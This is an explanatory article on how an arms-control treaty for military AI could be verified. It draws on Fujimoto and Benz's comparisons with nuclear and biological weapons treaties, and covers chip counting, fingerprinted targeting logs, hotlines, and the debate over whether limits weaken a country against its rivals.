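A treaty would need a way to detect cheating even if every major power signed it. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the missiles covered by a 1987 nuclear treaty. That treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart without opening them, by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether a language model will recommend a reckless attack, and research on the inner workings of models hasn't produced evidence rival governments would accept.

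Software is also much easier to change than a missile. If a treaty required an officer to approve every attack, inspectors could check that a drone system requires that approval, but once they left, its owner could remove the requirement in seconds. Building a banned missile, by contrast, takes a factory and months of work, which satellites may detect.

Fujimoto and Benz also see a parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators have failed for decades to agree on formal inspections under the convention, because many companies and laboratories do relevant research and the same work can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Military AI has both problems, and its products are even easier to copy.

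One possible solution is to monitor computing power, since inspectors can count the chips it depends on. Fujimoto and Benz suggest doing this only for military systems, where they expect computing power to be a better indicator of danger than it is for AI generally. They present this as a hypothesis to test. The approach seems least promising for LLMs, because armed forces mostly use models that companies trained for civilians, and a data centre running a chatbot for travel forms could run a targeting assistant the next day.

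Governments might do better to verify particular events. Each day, a government could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of its targeting logs, without revealing their contents. After a disputed strike, the government would show the relevant log to agreed investigators, who could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This would make it harder to invent an explanation afterwards, though it wouldn't prove that the original entries were true or that the government had logged every attack.

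Some useful agreements need little verification. Fujimoto and Benz describe confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. Two countries could set up a hotline for accidents that involve AI, or exchange descriptions of how they test their systems. An explanation within minutes might keep a government from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, but the government would still have to decide whether to believe it. That is difficult when the operator can't fully explain the model's behaviour.

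### Whether limits help rivals

Critics of arms control argue that openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and that an agreement can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power. The argument against limiting only one's own forces is that if American officers must wait for approval while a rival's drones attack at once, the Americans may lose. This is plausible, since a senior figure in Ukraine's arms industry told New Scientist in June 2026 that fully autonomous drones had already killed Russian soldiers, although nobody has confirmed this.

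History supports the worry that a rival may well treat someone else's restraint as an opportunity. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the convention banning them in 1972 but secretly expanded its own programme.

But the Soviet programme didn't give Moscow a decisive advantage, and the United States kept other ways to deter an attack. How much a limit weakens a military depends on the military value of the use it forbids. A rule that a person must approve every shot at an incoming missile could be fatal. A ban on analysing purchased records about Americans without a warrant would barely help the Chinese army, though it might occasionally make a foreign spy harder to find. Testing and logs can even make a force more effective by helping it avoid mistakes such as bombing a school, which wastes missiles and turns people against the country that fired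 them.

Fujimoto and Benz add that each country may have an interest in its enemy keeping people in control. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Americans were safer because someone on the other side could doubt the computer. This gives the United States and Russia good reason to want human control of nuclear decisions in both countries, even if neither trusts the other. The argument is much less persuasive for small drones, where one side may gain an immediate advantage by removing the operator and a single mistake is unlikely to start a nuclear war.
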